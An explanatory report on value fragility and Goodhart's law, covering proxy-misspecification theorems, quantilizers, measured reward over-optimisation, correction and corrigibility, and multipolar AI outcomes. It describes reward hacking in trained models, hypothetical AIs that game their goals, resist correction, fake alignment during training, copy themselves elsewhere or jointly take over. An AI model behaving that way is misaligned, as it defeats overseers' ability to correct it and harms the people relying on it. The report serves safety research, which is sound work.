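Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. D is a measure of how much better T is than what a random objective would achieve. If q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that a random objective yields, then

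D = T × log(T/q) + (1 − T) × log((1 − T)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the idea with a simpler case. Suppose each outcome has a random label from 1 to L, and the environment will allow only the outcomes with one of these labels, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The agent will choose the allowed outcome with the highest proxy value, so for most of the L labels, the outcome with the highest proxy value must be a good one. Getting each of these right takes about D bits, so the total is about L × D bits. They compare this to a contingency plan, which has to name another safe outcome whenever the preferred one is impossible.

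The bound depends heavily on the numbers used. If T is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That would be a lot of human feedback to collect, though a phone could store it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure: specifying one outcome for the grid or a similar system could take terabytes, and the plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. For D to reach a terabyte when T is 0.5, q has to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). It could conceivably be that small if an outcome is a very long recording of events and almost every possible recording is meaningless noise. But then most of the information would only rule out turning the world into noise.

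An agent might learn that much from the current state of the world, since people have already arranged a lot of it to suit themselves. The theorem rules this out by assuming that an agent can learn nothing about which outcomes are good from knowing which ones are attainable.

It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If the designer says that one year of uninterrupted electricity is good, the agent learns nothing about another year that differs only by a single log entry. No real system learns like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The bound is the same except that p is now the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome.

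They argue that this hardly helps, because the outcomes in a group may all be about equally hard to attain. If they are either all within reach or all out of reach, and each has a one in a billion chance of being within reach, then the group has the same chance. This seems wrong for many of the groups that people care about. No agent could make a year's weather and electricity demand follow an exact record, but a capable one could prevent blackouts in almost any weather. If the chance of reaching the group "no blackouts this year" is one half, the bound in the example above falls from 4 billion bits to 8 bits.

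The theorem gives only a lower bound, so specifying a safe objective could take much more information than it implies. Even so, the case for catastrophe depends on how well AI systems generalise from what people tell them, and the theorem mostly assumes an answer to that question. The result is also an average over possible true reward functions, so a designer whose proxy contains less than the required information could still get lucky.

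Marklund and colleagues mention another limit. Developers often stop an AI's training early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so it may not be maximising anything explicitly. Whether such a system would behave as if it were is a question they leave open. (They also show that a less capable agent can do some good even with a poor proxy.)

### Errors with heavy tails

An actor can also choose badly because very high ratings come from error more often than from real merit. Suppose each option's rating is its true value plus a random error independent of that value. Whether strong selection helps then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

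Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. In one case, the chance that the error in its rating exceeds t is e^−t, which shrinks very fast as t grows. In the other, the chance is 1/t² for t above 1, which shrinks much more slowly. Statisticians call this second kind of error heavy-tailed. The table gives the odds that an option rated above a given cutoff is worth 10 rather than 0.

| Cutoff | Fast-shrinking errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
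|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 22,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | about 22,000 to 1 | 1.23 to 1 |
| 1,000 | about 22,000 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

If the probability of an error falls quickly with its size, a rating above 20 is excellent evidence that an option is good. If errors are heavy-tailed, a rating above 20 is still fair evidence, but a rating above 1,000 is almost none. To be rated above 1,000, a good option worth 10 needs an error above 990 and a bad option worth 0 needs an error above 1,000, and these are about equally likely. So when errors are heavy-tailed, an actor that selects more and more strongly ends up with options no better than average.

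*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, applies this concern to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. According to Cross and colleagues, the paper finds conditions under which a catastrophic form of Goodhart's law is likely. A standard precaution is to penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, but according to the paper's subtitle, this does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

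This could happen with the heavy-tailed errors described above. Suppose a model behaves as it did originally 99.9% of the time, but one time in a thousand it gives an answer whose rating is too high by more than a million. Its average rating goes up by about 2,000, but the average true value of its answers stays the same. The model has hardly changed, so the KL divergence from its original behaviour is less than 0.03.

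When errors are heavy-tailed, strong selection leaves the actor with an average option rather than the worst one. How bad that is depends on the options available. An average answer from a well-behaved language model is fine, and the developers lose only the improvement they hoped for. But if the options are all the ways of arranging matter, an average one is worthless. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of true value. Strong selection could do much better than average if the errors mostly occur among good options, or much worse if they mostly occur among terrible ones.

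### Not knowing the goal at all

Turner has claimed that an actor with maximal uncertainty about the true goal cannot guarantee more than half of the attainable value. A short argument gives the same figure. Suppose the worst attainable outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1 under one possible goal, and the actor can't rule out the opposite goal, under which each outcome scores 1 minus its original score. Any outcome's two scores add up to 1, so at least one of them is half or less. The actor can guarantee an expected score of half by tossing a fair coin to choose between the best outcome and the worst.

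With more possible goals, the guarantee can be much smaller. If there are 1,000 outcomes and any one of them might be the only one with value, the best the actor can do is pick at random and expect a thousandth of the attainable value.

This result is about ignorance, and an actor with a slightly wrong goal knows a great deal about the right one, so we can conclude little directly from it about whether value is fragile. But it shows that confidence can do more harm than ignorance. An actor that is sure of a goal but has it backwards gets none of the value, while one that knows the goal might be reversed can still secure half.

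### What the theorems have in common

The results cover different sets of faulty goals, which affects how much each can say about the danger from a real AI.

| Result | What is wrong with the goal | Which faulty goals do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | It omits an attribute | All of them, if the floors are low enough and no gain can compensate |
| Cross and colleagues | It is wrong about a few outcomes, or about trade-offs | At least one |
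| Marklund and colleagues | It contains too little information | The average one |
| Heavy-tailed errors | Its largest errors are too common | Typical ones, which do no better than chance |

In all of these cases, disaster requires strong optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot improves the platform for the first half of its optimisation, and Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by what happens as optimising power grows without limit. Disaster also requires the goal to stay fixed while the actor pursues it. If the platform's designers had added diversity to the proxy when it began to fall, the robot would have had no reason to drive diversity to its minimum.

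The errors must also concern outcomes the actor can reach. Suppose the railway's switches had a mechanical lock that stopped both from turning at once. The AI rates the three remaining settings correctly, so it would choose the best of them, and both trains would go straight through.

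## Limits on optimisation and the chance to correct mistakes

An actor with a faulty goal may still do a lot of good if it optimises only moderately, or if people can correct it before the damage becomes permanent. The Boltzmann optimiser shows the effect of moderation when it chooses among the thousand outcomes using ratings that are correct except that the worst outcome is rated 1.

| Optimising power k | Chance of the worst outcome | Value with the mistake | Value with correct ratings |
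|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 1.00 |

More power (higher k) helps the actor avoid mediocre outcomes, but it also makes the worst outcome more likely. At k = 0, the average outcome is worth only 0.5, so more power can help a lot. By k = 30, the actor picks an outcome worth more than 0.9 over 90% of the time, so extra power can add little. For k between about 10 and 100, mediocre choices reduce the average value by roughly 1/k, and the mistake reduces it by roughly k/1,000. The total loss is smallest when k is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

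The loss from the mistake is the gap between the last two columns, and it grows with every increase in power. Between k = 10 and k = 30 it roughly triples, from 0.009 to 0.029, even though the actor's results improve. Value therefore becomes more fragile well before any problem is apparent.

A designer who wanted to stop at the peak would need to know how rare and how large the mistake is. With one mistake among a million outcomes, the best k is about 1,000 and gives a value of 0.998, but the same k gives 0.37 with one mistake among a thousand. If the actor rated the worst of the thousand outcomes 2 instead of 1, the value would peak at about 0.68 near k = 3 and fall to 0.004 by k = 10.

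### Constraining capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues, who argue that a highly capable agent needs an enormous amount of information to avoid catastrophe, also prove that a constrained agent can do some good with almost none. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Their agent begins with a set of policies that are equally good choices for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then adjusts the probability of each policy to maximise

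λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting probabilities

where λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser again, applied to policies instead of outcomes, with λ in place of k.

According to the theorem, some proxies with arbitrarily little information still let the agent beat the starting policies on average, at some level of pressure. This requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

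The proof uses a proxy made of a tiny fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. The noise is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones, so at very low pressure its effects cancel on average, leaving a slight pull towards the better policies. As the pressure rises from zero, the average true value grows at a rate equal to that tiny fraction times the variance in true value among the starting policies.

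The thousand outcomes behave similarly. At k = 0, value rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the ratings and the true values, and the mistake lowers this rate only from 0.0833 to 0.0828. So a little optimisation is bound to help, however badly things go later.

Marklund and colleagues say that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes", but their theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny. It also holds only for a suitably chosen proxy. If the proxy tended to give higher scores to the worse starting policies, the agent would do harm from the first increase in optimisation pressure. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ.

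Marklund and colleagues interpret the usual precautions (penalties on KL divergence and early stopping) as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. They add that such limits also reduce the good an AI can do, so they want safeguards that don't sacrifice capability.

### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers have found similar rises and falls in trained models. In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could compare a proxy's score with a known standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model had moved from its original behaviour, and then declined. While the reward was rising, a model had to move four times as far to gain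 twice as much.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of preference data but didn't identify a law for its effect. Developers might have used such a law to estimate how far they could safely optimise with the data they had.

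In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions, rewarding it based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. They also measured a gold score on a different set of health questions. Both the rubric score and the gold score rose until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the rubric score had reached 72%, while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

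*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from the earliest measurements while its proxy reward rose. On 84 test questions, it answered 42 correctly at step 15 of training, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45. The sample is small, but accuracy also fell by 43 percentage points in a separate comparison on 320 questions before and after training. After training, the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

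At step 45 the legal model's KL divergence from its original behaviour was only about 0.007, so a penalty on divergence would have barely registered the change. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps, lists this as a general weakness of such penalties, because the measure of distance is unrelated to risk and developers find it hard to tune.

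Moderation helped in an experiment with robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control system generated 75 candidate actions and a verifier scored them. The researchers compared always taking the top-scoring candidate with a softer rule that only made high scorers more likely. The softer rule has a parameter, β, that plays the same role as k. Under one type of error, which the researchers call under-responsive dynamics, they got these results:

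| How the robot chose | Safe completion of the task | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Softer selection, β = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Always the top score | 48.7% | 7.8% |

Very soft selection lost most of the gain. The best β also depended on the type of error and on whether the researchers looked at completions or violations, so they consider the method modestly helpful.

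True reward does not always rise and then fall as selection on an imperfect proxy increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. This proxy still ranks outputs correctly, so no amount of selection does harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

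The last of these is easy to construct. Suppose that, of 1,000 outcomes, one is worth 1 and the actor rates it 1, 99 are worthless but the actor rates them 0.9, and the other 900 are worth 0.5 and the actor rates them 0.5. A Boltzmann optimiser obtains an average value of 0.45 at k = 0, 0.09 at k = 10 and 0.996 at k = 100. Someone who saw the results worsen by k = 10 and reduced the optimiser's power would improve them, but would miss the nearly perfect result at k = 100.

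The experiments confirm that over-optimisation happens in practice, but the losses were mostly far from total. The medical model lost about a tenth of its best score, and the robot did better with the strongest selection than with no selection. Gold scores are also only a stand-in for human values, and none of the models could change much beyond its own answers or movements.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

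A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of its options. These options come from a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The design comes with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the quantilizer's goal. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

Let b(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and c(a) the harm it does that the actor's goal leaves out. Harm can't be negative. A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q and scales up what remains, so it takes any action with probability at most b(a)/q. Therefore

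expected harm ≤ sum of c(a) × b(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If q is 1%, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the base distribution. Taylor's example of a dangerous maximiser is a program that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If human traders' actions cause a crash one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer based on them would cause a crash at most one time in 10,000, while a maximiser might cause one every time.

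Taylor shows that a quantilizer is the best design under this kind of limit. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, an actor does best by giving its highest-rated actions the maximum allowed probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a 1% quantilizer does.

With the thousand outcomes and a uniform base, a 10% quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing the worst outcome, which is ten times the base rate and the most the guarantee allows. As q falls from 10%, the value rises from 0.94 to about 0.96 at 4.5%, then drops to 0.90 at 1% and to zero at 0.1%.

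Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. For the robot choosing among 75 candidates, this limit is 75 times the original rate of violations. The original rate was 10.3%, so the guarantee offered no protection, although violations fell in practice. The guarantee is useful only for harms that are extremely rare under the base distribution.

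The limit applies to rare good actions as well as rare bad ones. If one human action in a million would lead to a cure for a disease, a 1% quantilizer selects it at most one time in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the benefits of quantilizers are unlikely to outweigh their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning in every situation, including safe ones. Cross and colleagues nevertheless recommend designs of this kind, because their theorems show that a catastrophic goal can pass a strict test before deployment.

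The guarantee also weakens quickly when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each one a human would have a one in ten chance of taking the harmful action. A human would complete the plan one time in ten billion. But if the faulty goal ranks the harmful action highest at every step, a 10% quantilizer that decides step by step will take it every time. If it chose among whole ten-step plans, it would complete the harmful one at most one time in a billion, but it would be much less capable.

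A quantilizer's safety also depends on the base distribution. If the ordinary human actions in it include some with terrible consequences, the quantilizer may make them up to 1/q times more likely. MIRI mentions one advantage of quantilizers over satisficers, which accept any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, because that would be good enough, but a quantilizer would rarely do this if humans rarely do.

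### Whether fragility needs extreme optimisation

Carlsmith leaves open how hard an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would have to optimise before it behaved very differently from one with the right ideas. Suppose the AI counts something as harmful only if somebody complains. While it answers customers' emails, this mistake makes little difference, because harmful replies usually bring complaints. But if it ran the whole company, it could reduce complaints by making them difficult to submit.

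Carlsmith thinks extreme optimisation matters because, as in extremal Goodhart, it makes actors with similar values stop acting alike. One of his examples is total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarians, who want the highest wellbeing per person. The two agree about every choice that leaves the size of the population unchanged. But if they could choose between 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each and 1 billion with a wellbeing of 50 each, the total utilitarian would choose the larger population and the average utilitarian the smaller one.

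A wider choice of options is enough to produce this disagreement, even if neither utilitarian tries any harder. "Extreme" optimisation can therefore mean strongly favouring the top-rated options or having a very wide range of options. A quantilizer limits how strongly an actor favours its top options, but it offers less protection if the base distribution includes dangerous ones. Restricting an AI to answering emails limits its options but does not stop it from choosing the worst of them.

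Carlsmith suspects that how far a superintelligence optimises depends partly on what kind of desires it has. The usual story is that extreme optimisation follows from intelligence, because any desire in a sufficiently powerful mind will reshape the world. But he doesn't think standard coherence arguments show that all sophisticated agents will end up maximising a utility function. An AI might care about how it acts as well as what results, care only about the near future, or have no use for vast resources.

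He also asks, only half seriously, how a less optimised future could be desirable, since "less optimised" sounds like "worse". The table of optimising power shows how: more power is always better if the ratings are correct, but only up to a point if they contain one mistake. An actor sure of its goal has no reason to hold back, but people unsure what goal they have given it have reason to want it to.

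### The race to correct mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the faulty goal stays as it is. Grace instead expected a race between people's corrections and AI's growing influence. She said the outcome was an empirical question and that she had seen little analysis of it.

A simple model shows what the race depends on. Let x be the error, meaning how far AI systems have moved the world from what people want. Faulty goals add to the error at a rate of a points a year, and people remove it at a rate of r times the current error. Then

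rate of change of x = a − r × x

If a is 2 and r is 0.5, the error settles at a/r, which is 4. At that level, people remove two points a year, as many as the AI systems add. The starting error makes no difference in the long run. If it were 40, people would remove more points than the AI systems added until the error came down to 4.

Now suppose a grows because AI systems make more and more of the world's decisions. The table shows the error after ten years if it starts at 4.

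| Drift a | Correction rate r | Error after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 4 |
| Doubles every year | Constant | about 1,700 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | about 125 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | 4 |

The model would stop being accurate long before the error reached 1,700, but it shows that improving at correction isn't enough if drift grows faster. If value falls with the square of the error, as it does near a smooth peak, an error of 125 loses nearly a thousand times as much value as an error of 4.

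There is little evidence on how fast people can correct AI systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Marklund and colleagues hope that continually updating the agent's goal will help more. A designer could comment on the agent's behaviour as it happens, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what people want. Their theorem on catastrophe covers only a fixed goal, so it doesn't rule this out. They also point out that people can usually fix a particular failure once they find it.

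The main difficulty may be noticing the failure. As the legal model's accuracy fell, a measure of how lawyerly its answers sounded rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so a client who judged it by its style would have thought it was improving. *MONA* lists other problems with fixing failures after they occur, including that developers may be too slow to replace a model and that the model may resist or copy itself elsewhere.

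A commenter on Grace's essay argued that deception would undermine her optimism. Ordinary training keeps pushing a slightly wrong goal towards the right one. If an AI has learned to behave well only to get through training, this pressure no longer acts on its real goal, which could be completely wrong. Such an AI could also interfere with attempts to correct it. In the model, r would then fall as the AI became more capable, which is when a rise in r would matter most.

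### AI that accepts correction

Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, argued that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, gives people a way to avoid disaster even if the AI's other goals are slightly wrong. An AI that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct it later, even if it had become powerful very quickly. Turner thought this comment was underrated. In his view, people would still be steering the future, using the AI's power.

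If Byrnes is right, corrigibility makes value much less fragile to errors in the rest of an AI's goal. But the outcome then depends on the corrigibility, which may also be slightly wrong. Suppose an AI asks permission for every action it recognises as irreversible, but fails to recognise one in a hundred irreversible actions. If it takes a thousand irreversible actions, about ten will go ahead without permission, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those ten actions do.

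A maximiser with a fixed goal isn't corrigible by default. Suppose it expects to score 0.9 on its current goal if people leave that goal alone, and 0.5 if they correct it. It will then give up anything worth less than 0.4 to prevent the correction. Designers who want a corrigible AI must change either its goal or the way it chooses. Asking permission helps only if the people giving it understand what they are approving.

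Another approach limits how far ahead an AI plans for reward. In *MONA*, the agent optimises only for the short term, while an overseer who thinks further ahead approves or disapproves of its steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this kind of training can prevent language-model agents from learning to exploit their rewards over several steps. It gives the agent less reason to set up a plan that the overseer doesn't understand, though the results still depend on the overseer's judgment.

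### Steps that cannot be undone

The main objection to relying on correction is that some steps are irreversible. If an AI that manages an electricity grid loosens the safety limits, engineers can tighten them again, but they can't undo a blackout that has already happened. Extinction is the extreme case. An AI that prevents anyone from changing its goal also ends correction, even if everyone survives.

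In the model of drift and correction, suppose that 5% of each year's drift is permanent. If a = 2 and r = 0.5, the part that people can correct settles at 3.8, but the permanent part grows by 0.1 a year. After a century the permanent part reaches 10, and it keeps growing no matter how well people correct the rest.

Irreversible disasters may also come all at once. If the risk of one stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37%, and over a long enough period a disaster is almost certain. But if people learn from their mistakes and reduce the risk by 5% each year, the chance of never having one is about 82%. To secure the long-term future, people have to reduce the risk of irreversible mistakes quickly enough that the total stays small. Most of that risk comes in the early years, when they have had the least practice.

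## Systems with many actors

When no single actor dominates, others can limit the damage done by an actor with a faulty goal. They can outbid it, refuse to deal with it, sue it or vote against it. But their own goals may be slightly wrong too, and many actors with slightly wrong goals might produce a future as bad as one such actor would alone.

Carlsmith calls this possibility multipolar value fragility. He imagines an agent A and a large group of other agents, all of whom have at least slightly different values on reflection. The claim is that if the group optimises the future intensely for its members' values, A should by default expect the result to be worth very little. Nobody with exactly A's values has any power in this scenario, so A can't hope that one of the many actors will want just what A wants. Carlsmith thinks such a perfect match is unlikely anyway.

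### One merged actor or many separate ones

One argument for the claim is that many actors will behave like one. Yudkowsky wrote that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". The usual reasoning is that actors with conflicting goals waste resources working against each other. If they can make credible promises, they all do better by agreeing on a compromise goal and pursuing it together. The merged actor's goal will still differ slightly from A's, so A is no better off than under a single ruler.

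Carlsmith replies that this is a prediction about what real actors would do and needs its own evidence. Even if the prediction is right, the argument has a gap, because a merged goal can be much closer to A's values than any of the goals that went into it.

Suppose A measures the value of a society by multiplying its health, freedom and knowledge. Three actors each control a third of all resources, and each has A's values with a different good missing. Any of them would create a worthless society if it ruled alone. But if they add their three goals together and maximise the total, they will divide resources equally between the three goods, as A would have done. If all three had left out freedom, the merged goal would leave it out too, and the result would be worthless.

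The other argument for multipolar fragility is that the actors will divide up the universe and each optimise its own share. In Carlsmith's example, one actor fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks. Someone who values none of these things has no reason to prefer this outcome to a universe filled only with paperclips.

If the three actors above divide everything up, the value of the result depends on whether the goods have to be in the same place. If each good, such as knowledge, can benefit people in other regions, only the totals matter and nothing is lost. If every life needs all three goods locally, each region lacks something essential and is worthless.

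Carlsmith doubts that actors would divide up the universe by default. Actors who live together constantly get in each other's way, and many people feel that this leads to something healthier, as in an ecosystem, but he doesn't see why it should make the future better by A's standard in particular. He also considers whether rivals would help by stopping each actor from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, if only this last stretch of optimisation does the damage, but he can't think of a convincing example. An actor with fewer options still picks its favourite of those that remain, so rivals help only if they happen to block the ruinous ones.

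A commenter on his essay suggests that actors might want others to run their own part of the world as they see fit. Values that include such respect wouldn't be fragile, though the commenter isn't sure the respect would survive reflection. Carlsmith thinks a little niceness would often be enough, particularly towards those who are easy to satisfy. For example, 1% of all resources is worth 0.99 to the saturating evaluator in the earlier table.

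Having many actors also reduces what each could gain by seizing power. Suppose 1,000 AI systems with different values would have to take over together and split all resources equally. Each would get 0.1%. If each would get that much anyway in a human-run future, none would gain anything by taking over, even if success were certain.

### Competition between values

A mixture of actors can also change over time, because some goals help the actors who hold them win. In "Can goodness compete?", a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first arises in an arms race, where all sides end up worse off than if they had agreed to build fewer weapons. This is hard to fix, but everyone wants to fix it. The second, harder problem is that actors with good values might lose even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards.

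The optimistic reply is what alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that an actor with good values can copy everything a paperclip maximiser does to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them. Carlsmith's counterexample is an actor that, like a swarm of locusts, wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for paperclips, would refuse to do that. The others can't make a deal with the locusts to slow down either, because the locusts value fast expansion for its own sake.

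A small advantage can matter a great deal if it compounds. If actors with a harmful goal start with a millionth of what everyone else has, and their holdings grow 1% faster each round, they catch up after about 1,400 rounds. A harmful change to one actor's goal could therefore decide the whole outcome, even if that actor held very little when the change happened.

This assumes that the locusts can keep expanding at other people's expense. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defending territory in space will be easier than attacking it, and estimates that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value in expectation. Stopping them might require a lot of central control, which has its own dangers.

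### Government for knaves

Some political thinkers have long tried to make outcomes depend less on anyone's motives. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorses the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", who acts only for private gain. The designer should divide power so that each group serves the public by pursuing its own interest. Hume argues that without such a design, people can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he considers no security at all.

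Hume thought the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave was sound in politics but "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He explained that people behave worse in groups, where their own side approves of whatever helps it. Majority voting makes this worse. In an assembly of 101 members, 50 knaves who always vote together can't pass anything alone, but 51 can pass whatever they like, and the assembly then acts as if it had no honest members.

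His best example relies on more than rules, though. The House of Commons controlled the money, and he thought it could have taken every other power from the crown. It held back because the crown could offer its members jobs, and because some members were honest. He also noticed that the same powers are too great for one king and too small for another, so nobody can set a monarch's powers at exactly the right level. Large assemblies are more predictable, since one assembly's members are on the whole about as able and virtuous as another's. In this report's terms, outcomes are more sensitive to one person's motivation under a monarch than under a large assembly.

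In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to robots and AI. If you had to move to another country, he argues, you would look for one where you could earn a living, buy what you wanted and not worry about theft or violence, rather than choose by how its people answer surveys about their values. Likewise, he thinks people should want AI systems that are capable and obey the law. An AI's values matter little to you if it can get what it wants only by trading with you.

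Hanson extends this to a time when machines are far more capable than people, which he compares to retiring abroad. Retired people have little work to offer, so they depend on the locals respecting their property. If the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very strange world. He allows for minor exceptions, such as disliking newcomers who crowd your favourite hiking trails.

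A reader objected that if engineers can make an AI value obedience to the law, they can presumably give it other good values too. This is a fair objection to the view that law avoids the alignment problem. As with the official who never breaks the law, it matters why the AI obeys. Its wish to obey could itself be slightly wrong, and fear of punishment works only if others are strong enough to punish the AI. Another reader made this last point, saying that such laws would need effective ways to prevent centralised power.

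*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply, agrees that law will matter more in practice but admits that shared values would be far better in principle. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be better if the economy wanted above all to please you. However, outsiders can't check what a very capable actor values. We ask a company to make cheap red paint, and later find that it has polluted the river. An inspector can check whether the company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, but not whether all its decisions are close to the best for society. According to the reply, values would matter most if one AI quickly came to dominate everything, since only its programmer would then have any say.

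The idea still has supporters among lawyers. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first approach" to alignment.

### A toll on a congested road

An example with two imaginary roads shows how a rule can make motives matter less. Everyone is driving to the same town. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

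Selfish drivers all choose the second road because it is never slower than the first, and the trip then takes them an hour. If half had used each road, the average trip would have taken 45 minutes.

Now suppose a share b of the drivers are altruists who want to minimise the total time that everyone spends driving. If b is at most one half, they all take the first road, and the average time is

b + (1 − b)²

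This is 0.81 hours when b is 0.25 and 0.75 hours when b is 0.5, so without a rule the result depends directly on how many drivers are altruists.

This changes if the second road has a toll that drivers value as much as half an hour of their time. Selfish drivers then leave the second road until it takes half an hour, because at that point the drive plus the toll is as bad for them as taking the first road. This splits drivers evenly between the roads, which is also what altruists want, since they ignore a toll that goes to someone else. If up to half of the drivers are malicious and the rest are selfish, the malicious ones still can't make things worse, because selfish drivers leave the second road when malicious drivers crowd onto it and fill the space when malicious drivers avoid it.

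| Drivers | Average hours, no toll | Average hours, with toll |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 1 | 0.75 |
| A quarter altruists, the rest selfish | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Half altruists, the rest selfish | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half malicious, the rest selfish | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters malicious, the rest selfish | 1 | 0.81 |

With a toll, the outcome depends on the motives and competence of the authority that sets it instead of the drivers'. Small mistakes do little harm, since a toll worth 0.4 or 0.6 hours gives an average travel time of 0.76 hours. But a toll worth an hour empties the second road, and the average goes back to 1 hour.

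Even a private owner of the second road who wanted only to maximise revenue would choose a toll worth exactly half an hour, so private interest would serve the public, as Hume hoped. But drivers would gain nothing, because those on the second road would pay in tolls what they saved in time. If the owner also bought the first road, drivers would have no alternative, and the owner could charge far more.

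### Saboteurs and altruists

Game theorists have measured how much a few players with bad motives can harm a group. They keep the game fixed and change some players' motives, which is the same comparison used to assess value fragility, though they don't use that term. They start from the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst stable outcome among selfish players divided by the lowest cost those players could achieve by cooperating. In 2006, *When Selfish Meets Evil*, by Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, added a price of malice, which is the cost of the worst stable outcome with some malicious players divided by the cost of the worst one without them.

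In the game, each owner of a computer on a grid either pays 1 for protection or risks losing L to a virus. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected neighbour. Malicious owners say they have protection but don't, and their losses don't count towards the total.

Take a grid of 100 by 100 computers, with L at 100. Suppose the owners in every second column buy protection. Each unprotected column then has a 1% chance of infection, so its owners expect to lose 1 each, which is exactly what protection costs. Nobody gains by changing, and the total cost is 10,000. (A planner could bring it down to about 4,600 by protecting every fifth row and column.)

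If each of ten neighbouring protected columns contains a liar, the virus can pass through all ten and spread across eleven unprotected columns, which raises the total cost to about 21,100. With 49 liars, all fifty unprotected columns are connected and the cost is about 257,000. Those liars are fewer than half a per cent of the owners, but they make the total cost nearly 26 times what it would be without them.

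For b malicious players and s selfish ones who don't suspect them, Moscibroda and colleagues show that the price of malice grows in proportion to

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)

until b reaches about half of L. After that, it is proportional to L itself.

The result is very different when owners know how many liars there are and prepare for the worst. With 100 known liars on the same grid, every honest owner buys protection, and the total cost is 9,900, almost the same as with no liars. Moscibroda and colleagues add that fear might make selfish players cooperate more and leave them better off than if nobody were malicious. They call this the fear factor, but the bound they prove for the virus game only allows for such an improvement and doesn't show that it happens.

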